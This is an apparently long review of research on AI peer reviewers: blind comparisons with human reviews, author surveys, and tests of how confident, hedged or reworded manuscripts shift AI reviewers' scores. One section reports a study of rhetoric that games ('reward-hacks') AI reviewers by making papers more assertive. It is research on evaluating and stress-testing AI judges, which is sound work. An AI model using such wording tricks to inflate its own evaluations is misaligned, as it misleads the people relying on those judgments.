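In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), GPT-5.5 compared each AI review with a human one, overall and in seven areas: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. GPT-5.5 first selected the areas that applied to each draft, so that a draft without figures wouldn't be judged on figures. The areas are therefore aspects of the draft that a review might help with, and "communication" seems to mean the clarity of the paper.

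An article from the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), gives the results by area for the version of Claude with web search:

| Area | Comparisons won by the AI review |
|---|---|
| Methods, weaknesses, sources | 100% |
| Figures and tables | 99% |
| Communication, framing, theory and idea | 92% each |

Communication is thus among the areas where Claude's lead was smallest. This is only slight evidence that clarity is a relative weakness, because all the percentages are close to the maximum and two other areas had the same result. On a scale from 0 to 10, human reviews averaged 2.95 for figures and tables, and Claude's averaged 7.57. 新智元 notes that many of the human reviews didn't mention figures and tables at all, so this gap, too, is partly due to omissions.

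The most common objection is that one language model was judging another. Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, cites research suggesting that models think alike. King and Worthington checked for bias in several ways. In one check, Claude rewrote all the human reviews in its own style without changing their arguments. None of the rewritten reviews won, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87. In another, they kept only the 44 pairs of similar length, and the AI review won every time.

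These checks make it unlikely that style or length decided the result, but they don't fully answer the objection. Two models may find the same passages unclear, in which case GPT-5.5 will approve of Claude's comments on them even if human readers find those passages clear. The Nature-family study described below gives this worry some support, since it found a 21% overlap between two AI reviewers' criticisms of a paper, compared with 3% between two human reviewers'. CoCoReviewBench has the opposite bias because it rewards comments that people would have made.

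Three former journal editors also judged some of the reviews. Each compared ten pairs, and they chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 comparisons. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that they didn't know a model had written one review in each pair. But EconoTimes points out in *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) that they hadn't read the drafts. Heng Li argues that editors who haven't studied a paper closely can't really evaluate the scientific depth of its reviews. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) passes on two more criticisms, that the editors may not have been specialists in the drafts' subjects and that a language model drew up the areas of comparison.

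For paper clarity there is a simpler problem. The editors chose between whole reviews, so the 92% for communication reflects only GPT-5.5's judgment.

GPT-5.5's overall ranking was also based on the reviews alone. Dolan reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it was given the manuscripts in a later check. A separate audit compared individual statements in the reviews with the drafts and found errors in 15.9% of the checks on human reviews and 5.5% of those on the reviews by Claude without tools. People rechecked 90 of the audit's verdicts and agreed with 87.

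The audit is good evidence that Claude didn't win by inventing faults. But it counted a statement as wrong only if the draft contained evidence against it. Like the judge in PRISM, it would therefore rarely flag a vague complaint about clarity.

### Raters who knew the paper

Authors can check every criticism of their own paper. At AAAI-26, where each submission received one AI review, Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and members of the programme committee, which includes the reviewers and those who oversee them, and received 5,834 responses. For each review, respondents rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

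Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of the nine criteria. AI reviews averaged 0.54 points higher for suggesting improvements to the paper's presentation, their third-largest lead after identifying technical errors (0.67) and raising points that respondents hadn't considered (0.61). Suggestions about research design came next, at 0.49.

The comparison wasn't blind, because AAAI labelled the AI reviews. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and committee members gave the rest. If authors are harsher raters than committee members, this difference would make the AI reviews look better in the combined averages. But the AI reviews' advantages were consistently larger among authors than among committee members, so the mix of raters can't fully explain them. Responding was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about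 AI reviewing may have been more likely to take part.

If a reviewer says that a paper leaves out a selection rule, its authors can check the text. But they are poorly placed to judge a complaint that the explanation of the scores is hard to follow, because they already know what they meant. They may dismiss a sound complaint, or accept a needless rewrite because it sounds reasonable.

Respondents also rated the AI reviews as more likely than human reviews to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and slightly more likely to contain wrong or unhelpful suggestions (by 0.11). In written comments, respondents mentioned that the system misread equations and tables, even though it received both the PDF and the extracted text. Such errors could easily lead to false complaints about notation. About half of the committee members (49.4%) agreed that the AI review had missed points that a human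 reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

Lemberger and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller survey in biology, reported in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*. They asked authors whose manuscripts had gone through Review Commons, a service that reviews preprints, to compare an AI review from the platform qed with all of their human reviews together, typically three. According to Heng Li's summary, the authors rated the human reviews better on everything except "clearness" and "politeness".

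Because "clearness" appears alongside politeness, it almost certainly describes the review, not the manuscript. If so, the result agrees with CoCoReviewBench, where most models also do better than people on review clarity. It doesn't show whether the AI reviewer found the unclear passages in the manuscript.

Much of the difference between the AAAI and Review Commons results may come from how the studies compared AI and human reviews. AAAI respondents rated each human review separately, whereas the Review Commons study grouped three human reviewers, who together will raise more points than any one of them. The fields and AI systems also differed. Two of the researchers in the Review Commons study had founded qed and another managed Review Commons, so the team had interests on both sides.

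### Scientists who checked each criticism

All of these raters judged whole reviews, so one excellent comment could make up for several poor ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study of papers from the Nature family of journals, had scientists rate each criticism of papers in their own subfield separately. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism.

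They judged three things in order:

1. **Correctness:** does the problem exist in the paper, and is the criticism clearly stated?
2. **Significance:** if the criticism is correct, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant?
3. **Evidence:** if it is correct and at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of the three criteria, and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the top-rated human's. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

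These results are nearly the opposite of a common worry, that AI reviewers make true but trivial comments. They also show why a composite score should be broken down into its components, since an editor might prefer the reviewer with the higher composite, while an author who has to answer every point might prefer the one who is wrong less often.

The researchers told the models to raise at most five criticisms per paper. The models averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. A reviewer limited to five points will tend to choose the weightiest, which raises the share that count as significant. In a comparison of whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's project page, which is close to parity but much less impressive than the composite suggests.

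The rating scheme gives typos and stylistic issues as examples of marginally significant points, so a reviewer who lists them will look less insightful even if every one is correct. Other clarity comments could still count as significant, such as pointing out that a paper doesn't explain how it selected a subset, because adding the explanation would meaningfully improve the paper. The correctness rating also depends on how clearly the reviewer states the point. A scientist might mark down a scribbled "sec 3: scores -> subset how??" even though it identifies a real problem.

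The study identifies 16 recurring weaknesses that AI reviewers have and human reviewers don't. Three of them account for most of the incorrect criticisms:

- a limited grasp of the methodological conventions of a subfield;
- losing track of content across long papers and supplementary files;
- an overly critical stance that inflates minor issues.

Each of the three weaknesses could produce a bad clarity comment, though none is about writing as such. A reviewer who doesn't know a field's conventions may demand an explanation that its readers don't need. One who loses track of a long paper may report that a definition is missing when it is in the supplement. One who inflates minor issues may do so with an inconsistent symbol or an awkward caption. The first two weaknesses matter for judging explanation sufficiency, which requires knowing both what the paper contains and what its readers already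 know.

Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% had no counterpart in the human reviews, and the scientists could accept or reject each of these by looking at the paper. But the main results combine criticisms on all subjects, so GPT-5.2's lead might come entirely from comments on methods and data.

### How far the ratings conflict with the benchmark

The studies differ most in what their raters knew and in what "clarity" meant, where it appeared at all.

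| Study | Who rated the reviews | Had they read the paper? | Closest item to clarity | Paper or review clarity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alahdab and colleagues | One editor | Not stated | Useful comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures | Paper |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Two editors | Not stated | Clear overall recommendation | Review |
| King and Worthington | GPT-5.5; three editors for whole reviews | Editors no; GPT-5.5 in a later check | Communication (GPT-5.5 only) | Paper |
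| Biswas and colleagues | Authors and committee members | Authors yes; committee members to varying degrees | Suggestions for improving presentation | Paper |
| Lemberger and colleagues | Authors | Yes | "Clearness" | Probably review |
| Nature-family study | 45 scientists | Yes | "Clearly stated", as part of correctness | Review |

AI reviewers scored higher than human reviewers on paper clarity in all three studies that included an item on it. In two of them, clarity was among the AI reviewers' larger leads, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's finding that clarity is their most consistent weakness. Only the AAAI survey combines an item on paper clarity with human raters who are known to have been familiar with the papers, so it deserves more weight than the BMJ figures, even though the BMJ gap is much larger.

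Much of the conflict could come from how studies score reviews that don't mention the writing. Suppose human reviewers comment on the writing in four reviews out of ten, and an editor rates those four 5 out of 5 and the other six 1. An AI reviewer comments on the writing every time and always gets a 3. Averaged over all the reviews, the AI reviewer leads by 3 to 2.6. If we count only the reviews that discuss the writing, as CoCoReviewBench does, the same ratings put the human reviewers ahead by 5 to 3.

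This explanation fits the BMJ data well, because the human marks were so low, and it fits the rapidPeer data on figures and tables. It fits machine-learning conferences less well, because most of the human reviews in CoCoReviewBench mention clarity. But many mention it only to say that the paper is well written, which wouldn't earn a high mark for suggesting improvements. The AAAI system also analyzed presentation in a separate round and received the formatted pages, unlike the models in CoCoReviewBench.

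The ratings are evidence against reading the benchmark as showing that AI reviewers have little useful to say about clarity. If most of their suggestions about presentation had been mistaken, the AAAI authors would probably have noticed. The ratings are still consistent with a weaker reading, that an AI reviewer's individual comments on clarity are less likely than a human reviewer's to identify the passages where readers get stuck. No study here compares AI and human comments on clarity one by one, checking them against the paper.

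The Nature-family ratings could supply that comparison if someone sorted the 2,960 criticisms by subject, without knowing who wrote them, and compared how often the scientists accepted AI and human criticisms of the writing, notation and explanation. Each AI review was limited to five criticisms, so few may be about clarity, but even a small sample would test the benchmark's finding more directly than another set of overall ratings.

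## How wording changes the scores AI reviewers give

AI reviewers may lag on clarity because they mistake polished or confident wording for clear explanation. Such a reviewer would prefer the polished version of the noisy-labels passage to the version in poor English, even though only the version in poor English gives the selection rule. A person who had tried to follow the method would often disagree with the AI reviewer.

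Researchers can test this idea by rewriting a paper without changing its scientific content, then comparing the reviews of the two versions.

### What a rewrite test must hold fixed

The two versions of the passage would make a poor test because they differ in content as well as in English. A proper test would need four versions, with and without the selection rule in both good and poor English. This would separate the effect of the wording on the clarity score from the effect of leaving out the rule. If AI reviewers confuse polish with clarity, the wording should change the score a lot and the rule very little.

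It is hard to reword a passage without changing its content, because small words can carry information. In the polished passage, a high score indicates that a label is "probably correct". If an editor deleted "probably" to sound more confident, the sentence would be false, because annotators sometimes agree on a wrong label.

Scores also vary by chance. In *Style over Substance?*, six models each reviewed the same ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of a single paper's scores was typically about half a point out of 10 for four of the models, but 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A test of how rewriting changes scores therefore needs many papers, and it must compare versions of the same paper reviewed by the same model under the same instructions.

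### Confident and hedged wording

The main experiment in *Style over Substance?* used the same 504 ICLR 2026 submissions as the study's comparison of AI and human scores. Half of them had been accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once in a more confident style and once in a more hedged one. Hedges are expressions such as "may" and "suggests", and boosters are their opposites, such as "clearly". The researchers instructed Opus 5 to preserve every claim, number, citation and technical term, keep the length about the same, and write both versions in grammatical academic English.

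The researchers used automatic checks to compare the content of the rewrites with the originals. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, passages in the rewrites scored at least 0.997 out of 1, although such a score might barely drop if a passage lost one crucial sentence. A stricter check of factual consistency, run in both directions, gave 0.965 for the confident versions and 0.895 for the hedged ones. The hedged score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and boosters before comparing, so at least part of the apparent change in content came from the hedges.

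Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately. The table shows how often each version got the higher overall score; the rest were ties. The last column shows the confident version's wins on the separate clarity score divided by the other version's wins.

| AI reviewer | Confident version higher | Hedged version higher | Average scores out of 10 | Ratio on clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 and 4.2 | 10 |
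| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 and 5.3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 and 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 and 6.7 | no significant effect |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 and 7.7 | no significant effect |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 and 4.5 | no significant effect |

All six models gave higher average scores to the confident versions, for both accepted and rejected papers. The average differences are less than a point, but they can change the decision on a paper near the acceptance threshold. With the threshold set at 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the hedged one for 21% of the papers, and the reverse for 2.8%.

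Most of the effect looks like a penalty for heavy hedging more than a reward for confidence. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, so the hedged versions were much further from ordinary scientific prose. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the originals above both rewrites.

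The researchers also added hedges to the confident versions, and all three models they tested gave lower scores. Removing the extra boosters significantly affected scores from only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding boosters to the hedged versions lowered scores further, perhaps because text that is both emphatic and tentative reads oddly.

The rewriting instructions also required Opus 5 to delete references to appendices, which the unmodified papers presumably kept. None of the AI reviewers received the appendices, but a reference such as "see Appendix B for the proof" may make a paper look more complete. This could explain why some models preferred the originals. It wouldn't affect the comparison between the confident and hedged versions, because the same instruction applied to both.

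### What happened to the clarity score

Confident wording raised the scores for soundness, significance and evidence from all six reviewers, but the clarity score from only three. The contrast was most striking in Gemma 3, which strongly preferred the confident versions overall but showed no significant preference on clarity. Perceived clarity is therefore very unlikely to explain its higher overall scores.

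The soundness and clarity categories overlap a little. In the reviewing instructions, soundness included whether the method was "clearly explained", and clarity meant that a paper was well structured, precise and accessible to its audience. A reviewer who thought the confident version explained the method better could have raised either score.

The same study tested language that linguists associate with native and non-native writers of English. The non-native versions contained no mistakes, but they used a narrower vocabulary and fewer academic phrases. For example, where a native version called something "no straightforward matter", the non-native one called it "difficult". Overall scores hardly changed, and none of the six models significantly favoured either version. On clarity, however, four of the six favoured the native versions, by ratios of 1.3 to 2.1.

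This supports a mild form of the hypothesis. Most of the reviewers gave slightly better clarity scores to more idiomatic wording, even though the explanations stayed the same. "Difficult" is at least as easy to understand as the more idiomatic "no straightforward matter", though some readers might agree that the idiomatic versions were clearer.

The models could tell the versions apart much better than the overall scores suggest. When the researchers told them to give substantial weight to linguistic style, GPT-5.5 preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred it 4.3 times as often. Under the ordinary instructions, the models evidently detected the difference but gave it little weight. Confident wording had more influence on their verdicts. In a test on 126 papers, all six models more often preferred a confident non-native version to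 a hedged native one, although for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the difference could have been due to chance.

The researchers also had another language model, Gemma 4, label the praise and criticism in the reviews. Native wording made the reviewers 3.0 percentage points more likely to praise a paper's presentation and 2.4 points less likely to criticise it. Wording can therefore change clarity comments as well as scores, but an effect this size would explain only a small part of the disagreement between AI and human reviewers.

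### Evidence, novelty and elaborate prose

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes on fewer papers. They took 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper in opposite directions on six features, such as how assertively it presented its novelty or how complex its language was. With the originals and the combined and repeated rewrites, there were 4,200 manuscripts.

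Five models reviewed the manuscripts: GPT-5.5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They received full PDFs with either standard instructions or strict ones that required concrete evidence for high ratings. The table shows the average change from the original paper's score. Paired numbers follow the order of the versions named in the row. Overall scores are out of 10 and presentation scores out of 4.

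| What the rewriters changed | Overall score | Presentation score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence: more or less emphasis on reported comparisons | +0.29, −0.30 | +0.05, +0.01 |
| Novelty: assertive or cautious claims | +0.19, −0.35 | +0.06, −0.01 |
| Scope: broader or narrower framing | +0.14, −0.29 | +0.04, +0.04 |
| Contributions: signposted or woven into the narrative | +0.19, +0.05 | +0.06, +0.03 |
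| Technical language: formal or plain | +0.14, +0.03 | +0.06, 0.00 |
| Vocabulary and syntax: complex or simple | +0.02, +0.01 | −0.04, +0.01 |

More complex language left the overall score almost unchanged and slightly lowered the presentation score. When Li, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over all the models and instructions, the complex version outscored the simple one for 62 of the 120 papers and scored lower for 51. By contrast, the version that emphasised its evidence outscored the version that played it down for 116 papers. If the AI reviewers simply mistook sophisticated English for clear writing, the complex version should have scored higher much more often.

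The features with large effects on the overall score also had little effect on presentation. Under the standard instructions, assertive and cautious claims of novelty differed by 0.22 points in the contribution score and 0.16 in soundness, but only 0.07 in presentation. For emphasis on evidence, the differences were 0.22, 0.16 and 0.02. As in the experiment on confidence, the reviewers seem to have treated assertive wording mainly as a sign of better science. This is a serious problem for AI reviewing, but a different one from confusing polish with clarity.

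Some of the effect may be legitimate. The rewriters could revise captions, tables and the discussion of results, and the automatic checks covered features such as citations, labels and equations but not the meaning of each sentence. If a rewrite points out the comparison that best supports a claim, the reader may understand the result more easily, and a careful human reviewer might raise the score too. The complex and simple versions are a cleaner test of wording because they were supposed to change only vocabulary and sentence structure. Their effect was close to zero.

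The effect of wording also depended on which model rewrote the paper and which model reviewed it. When Li, Wang and colleagues asked for more assertive, formal and complex wording across all six features at once, papers rewritten by Opus 4.8 gained 0.38 points on average, and those rewritten by GPT-5.5 gained 0.03. Claude Sonnet 5, as a reviewer, scored most kinds of rewrite below the originals.

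Papers that an AI reviewer first scored low tended to score higher after almost any rewrite, and those it first scored high tended to score lower. Most papers got one review per version, so an unusually harsh or generous first score would probably be followed by a more typical one even if the wording had no effect. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the pattern.

### Papers with damaged presentation

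The experiments described so far kept the writing at a professional standard. They show whether better or bolder wording raises scores, but not whether AI reviewers notice when a paper becomes hard to follow.

In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o add typographical errors or disorganised text to 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024, then review both the original and damaged versions. The average presentation score was the same to two decimal places, and the overall score fell by 0.04 out of 10. Presentation scores fell significantly only after GPT-4o removed details of the method.

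GPT-4o also acted as a meta-reviewer, with access to the human reviews and the authors' reply. In this role, it gave papers with damaged presentation overall scores 0.06 to 0.47 points higher than the originals, depending on the instructions. Exaggerating a paper's contribution or removing technical details raised the scores by almost the same amounts, so the increase probably had little to do with presentation. This suggests that small changes in these scores don't reliably measure what the model detected.

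If GPT-4o had been very sensitive to surface polish, the damage should have lowered the papers' scores more. The result therefore counts against the hypothesis for that model, but it also suggests a different weakness, that GPT-4o hardly penalised bad presentation. Typos and disorganisation need separate tests, because a reviewer may reasonably ignore a misspelled word but shouldn't ignore a method section in the wrong order. GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so this experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

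A more informative test would keep every sentence fluent and make only the explanation worse. In the noisy-labels paper, for instance, researchers could move the definition of τ to a later section and leave everything else unchanged. If the clarity score stayed the same and no comment mentioned τ, the AI reviewer would have missed a fault that fluent writing can hide.

The closest comparison in the 2026 experiments is between signposting a paper's contributions and weaving them into the narrative. Signposting raised the presentation score by 0.03 points more. But both versions were competently organised, so a good reviewer would probably give them similar scores.

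### The missing human comparison

None of these three studies had people review the rewritten or damaged papers. *Style over Substance?* and Li, Wang and colleagues compare AI scores with human ones only for the original papers. The rewrite tests can therefore show that wording influences AI reviewers, but not that it influences them more than it influences people. Without that comparison, the tests can't explain why AI reviewers judge clarity less well than people do.

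Wording can affect human ratings too. *Style over Substance?* cites a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, who found preliminary evidence that academics rate the same abstract lower when it is written in non-native-like English. If human reviewers react more strongly than AI reviewers to non-native English, some of their disagreement about clarity could come from human bias.

The same paper cites a study by Kousha and Thelwall (2026) that did compare AI and expert judgments, but without rewriting any papers. In many fields, linguistic complexity and text length were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's evaluations of research than with experts' evaluations. This seems to conflict with the rewrite test, where complex language had a near-zero effect. The rewrite test is the better evidence on whether complexity itself raises scores, at least for the five models that Li, Wang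 and colleagues tested. Papers with more complex language may differ in other ways, such as the difficulty of their subject, and a rewrite test removes most of those differences.

### Generous scores

An AI reviewer could also judge clarity poorly by being too lenient. If it gives almost every paper a 3 out of 4 for presentation, the score is little help in identifying which papers are hard to follow, whatever the wording.

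On the 120 original papers, human reviewers gave an average overall rating of 4.78 out of 10. Under the standard instructions, all five AI reviewers gave higher average ratings, from 5.20 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 7.72 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Under the strict instructions, three of them fell below the human average. The strict instructions lowered the rewritten papers' overall scores by 1.36 points on average but hardly changed the differences between originals and rewrites, so the AI reviewers remained about as sensitive to wording.

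On the original papers, the strict instructions lowered the average presentation score only from 3.30 to 3.26, while contribution fell from 3.18 to 2.68 and soundness from 3.12 to 2.81. This may be because the instructions were mainly about scientific evidence. Still, the result suggests that telling an AI reviewer to be tougher may not make it tougher on the writing. Human presentation scores for the same papers would show whether 3.3 is too high.

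Leniency also differs greatly between models. For the original versions of the 504 papers in *Style over Substance?*, average overall scores ranged from 3.55 for GPT-5.5 to 8.02 for Qwen3 VL. An 8 meant a strong accept in the scoring guide, yet the conference had rejected half of those papers. However, a model can give high overall scores and still score the writing low.

A small brain-imaging study directly compared human and AI ratings of clarity, but for single statements instead of papers. In *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines*, Can, Tran and colleagues (2026) used sentence templates to generate scientific claims from brain-scan measurements. Three specialists, in neuroscience, geriatrics and radiology, rated 60 of the claims from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and ChatGPT and Gemini rated the same claims.

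The specialists' clarity ratings averaged about 4.20. Both models tended to score higher, though they had less than a point of room to do so. The specialists agreed with one another only moderately. The reliability of their averaged clarity ratings was 0.665, which implies an agreement of about 0.40 between any two of them.

Their written comments are more informative than the averages. They complained, among other things, about opaque names for brain regions and for the atlases that define them. These names may not be opaque to a language model whose training data contains them many times, so it may give a high clarity mark to a sentence with terms that a geriatrician has to look up. Can and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the models may just give higher marks in general.

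## Judging whether a paper has explained enough

Whether a text explains enough depends on who is reading it. One claim in the polished noisy-labels passage is that a high agreement score indicates a label that is probably correct. Someone who works with crowdsourced data can supply the reason, which is that independent annotators rarely make the same mistake. A newcomer has to take the claim on trust. Adding a sentence to explain the reason would help the newcomer, though it would slightly bore the specialist.

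Readers with background knowledge can work out why agreement indicates a correct label, but they can only guess the missing selection rule. A specialist may assume sampling with probability s, but nothing in the passage confirms it. Because a confident guess feels like understanding, the specialist may even be less likely than the newcomer to complain.

*IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that catches gaps like the selection rule. A method description is ready to implement if a competent programmer could build a faithful first version without unsupported assumptions about the core method. It isn't ready if two competent programmers could make materially different choices and nothing shows which one the authors intended. The noisy-labels passage fails this test even for specialists. A description that passes can still confuse a newcomer, because the test assumes a competent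 reader.

### The gap-filling hypothesis

AI reviewers may comment poorly on clarity because they fill gaps in a paper from what they already know, without registering that the authors left them. This hypothesis has three premises:

- The model can supply the missing step, or at least a plausible substitute.
- It doesn't keep track of the fact that the step came from outside the paper.
- It doesn't consider a reader who couldn't supply the step.

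The hypothesis requires the model to fail in two ways. It must fail to keep track of what the paper says, because otherwise it could report a gap without considering other readers. It must also fail to consider how a newcomer would follow the argument, because doing so might reveal the gap even if the model had filled it in at first.

Human experts have a similar problem, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Citing a 2007 paper by the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, Zhang (2026) describes it in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* as difficulty setting aside what one knows when reasoning about someone who knows less. It is a familiar reason authors leave out steps, and it can also affect a reviewer who works on the same subject.

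If human reviewers have this problem too, it must affect models more to explain why they lag behind. It plausibly does, because few people are expert in everything a paper draws on, so most human reviewers get stuck somewhere and notice that something is missing. A language model has been trained on text about nearly every subject and may seldom get stuck.

### Supplying the missing step

In one astrophysics case, models supplied a substitute for a missing step. In *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models*, Lin and Sie (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet increasing amounts of a paper that reconstructs the spectra of small bodies beyond Neptune from a few brightness measurements. None of the models found a workable method from the title alone, but all three wrote programs that reconstructed the average spectrum well when given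 the full description.

All three programs, however, understated the uncertainty in their results because they treated quantities that vary together as independent. The paper's authors had modelled this dependence but hadn't mentioned it in the manuscript, and the experiment led them to add it before publication. Anyone who judged the manuscript by whether a model could turn it into a working program would have missed the omission.

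Ma and colleagues studied more cases and got a less clear-cut result. They collected 163 real gaps from reproducibility reports and from GitHub issues, where programmers ask authors about published code. For 50 of these, they asked GPT-5.6-Sol to turn the incomplete description into a plan that was ready to implement. It recovered the missing detail in 14% of cases, compared with 98% when they gave it the answer.

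The low figure is unsurprising, since background knowledge often can't supply the missing details. But human annotators found unsupported assumptions in only 6% of the plans. In most cases the model neither recovered the missing detail nor invented one, and its plan left much the same gap as the original description. This counts against the idea that models habitually fill gaps.

A program has to do something at every step, so whoever writes it must fill in any necessary details the description leaves out. In another 20 cases, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote code from plans based on incomplete descriptions. The code ran in 70% of cases but implemented the intended detail in only 30%.

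Gaps like these are common in published work. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to reproduce astronomy papers, found that 11 of 13 papers from *Nature* had at least one ambiguity that prevented a unique reproduction. In a closer study of one analysis, 12 workable versions gave spatial scales from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, compared with a published value of about 2.70.

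### Noticing that something is missing

Models can miss an omission even when they have the complete text for comparison. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Flash with reasoning on, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and GPT-4o had 42.0%. When the researchers instead inserted lines that were not in the original, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code.

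Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of its input to other parts, because a deleted line leaves nothing to relate to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. The models tested are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but the explanation is still an alternative to gap-filling. A model might miss an omission because nothing in the text marks it, whether or not the model could have supplied the missing content.

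*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in medicine. The study tested language models that check clinical notes against a transcript of the consultation. It used 495 pairs of notes, each consisting of a sound note and a copy with one fact removed, added or altered. Across eight designs using a GPT model, the model scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, and 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed, where 50% is chance. Two of the designs gave a similar contrast with a Gemini model.

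The models did better when prompted to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. They flagged 36.9% of the notes that had omissions, compared with 8.3% for the best of the original designs, and both had a false-alarm rate of about 6%. The new prompt also gave the models room to reason, which the original designs didn't, so listing the facts may not account for all of the improvement.

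Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of both the errors and the omissions. The task was different, so this is only a hint that people don't share the models' particular weakness with omissions.

A reviewer has no transcript to compare a paper with. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues formally that a reviewer can check only the candidates it names, so it misses anything it fails to think of. To notice that the noisy-labels passage lacks a selection rule, a reviewer must first realise that the method needs one. A person who tries to carry out the method will discover this when they reach the scores and don't know what to do with them. A model could do the same, but a request to list strengths and weaknesses doesn't require it to.

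In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by deleting it. He then ran the papers through nine configurations of general-purpose models and two commercial review tools, without giving them the original text. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors. Every system missed the same seven, all of which were omissions. One was a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

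This suggests that omissions are the hardest errors to catch, but Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so their detection rate is unknown. The systems probably caught many of them, since together they found 93 of the 100 errors. Litvak also didn't check whether the systems' other complaints were correct.

### Finding the gap that stops a reader

Ma and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model can judge if an explanation is sufficient. They gave 13 models short method descriptions, each with one known gap. The models had to decide whether a description was ready to implement, identify the gap, and, once told what it was, ask for the information needed to fill it. Two machine-learning researchers did the same tasks on a sample, and a third settled their disagreements. The table gives scores on the real gaps.

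| Task | GPT-5.6-Sol | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the description is ready (F1) | 67.5% | 91.0% |
| Identify and classify the gap | 9.6% | 52.0% |
| Ask for the right information, once told the gap | 80.6% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest score of the 13 models on all three tasks. Its score of 9.6% understates how well it found gaps, because an answer counted only if the model also put the gap in the right one of ten categories. Without the category requirement, it identified 40.5% of the gaps. People did better even with the requirement, scoring 52.0%, but a third person settled their disagreements, and their sample contained only 50 of the real gaps.

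When someone pointed out a gap in a paper, GPT-5.6-Sol asked for the right information 80.6% of the time. Without that help, it did so 13.6% of the time. In most cases, it could evidently recognize what was missing but didn't find the gap unaided.

In 66.3% of cases in the version with categories, the model named a different problem from the one that had stopped the programmers, and in another 17.8% it named a neighbouring decision. Gap-filling would predict that the model is satisfied with the description, but the task required it to name a gap, so it couldn't answer that nothing was missing. If AI reviewers behave the same way, their clarity comments will look reasonable but disagree with those of human reviewers, which is the pattern in CoCoReviewBench.

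More direct evidence of gap-filling comes from logic problems. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a derivation by QwQ-32B that draws a conclusion from two facts but omits the rule connecting them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language models evaluating the derivation accepted it. The researchers think these models supplied the missing rule themselves. This is what the hypothesis predicts, but it is only one example.

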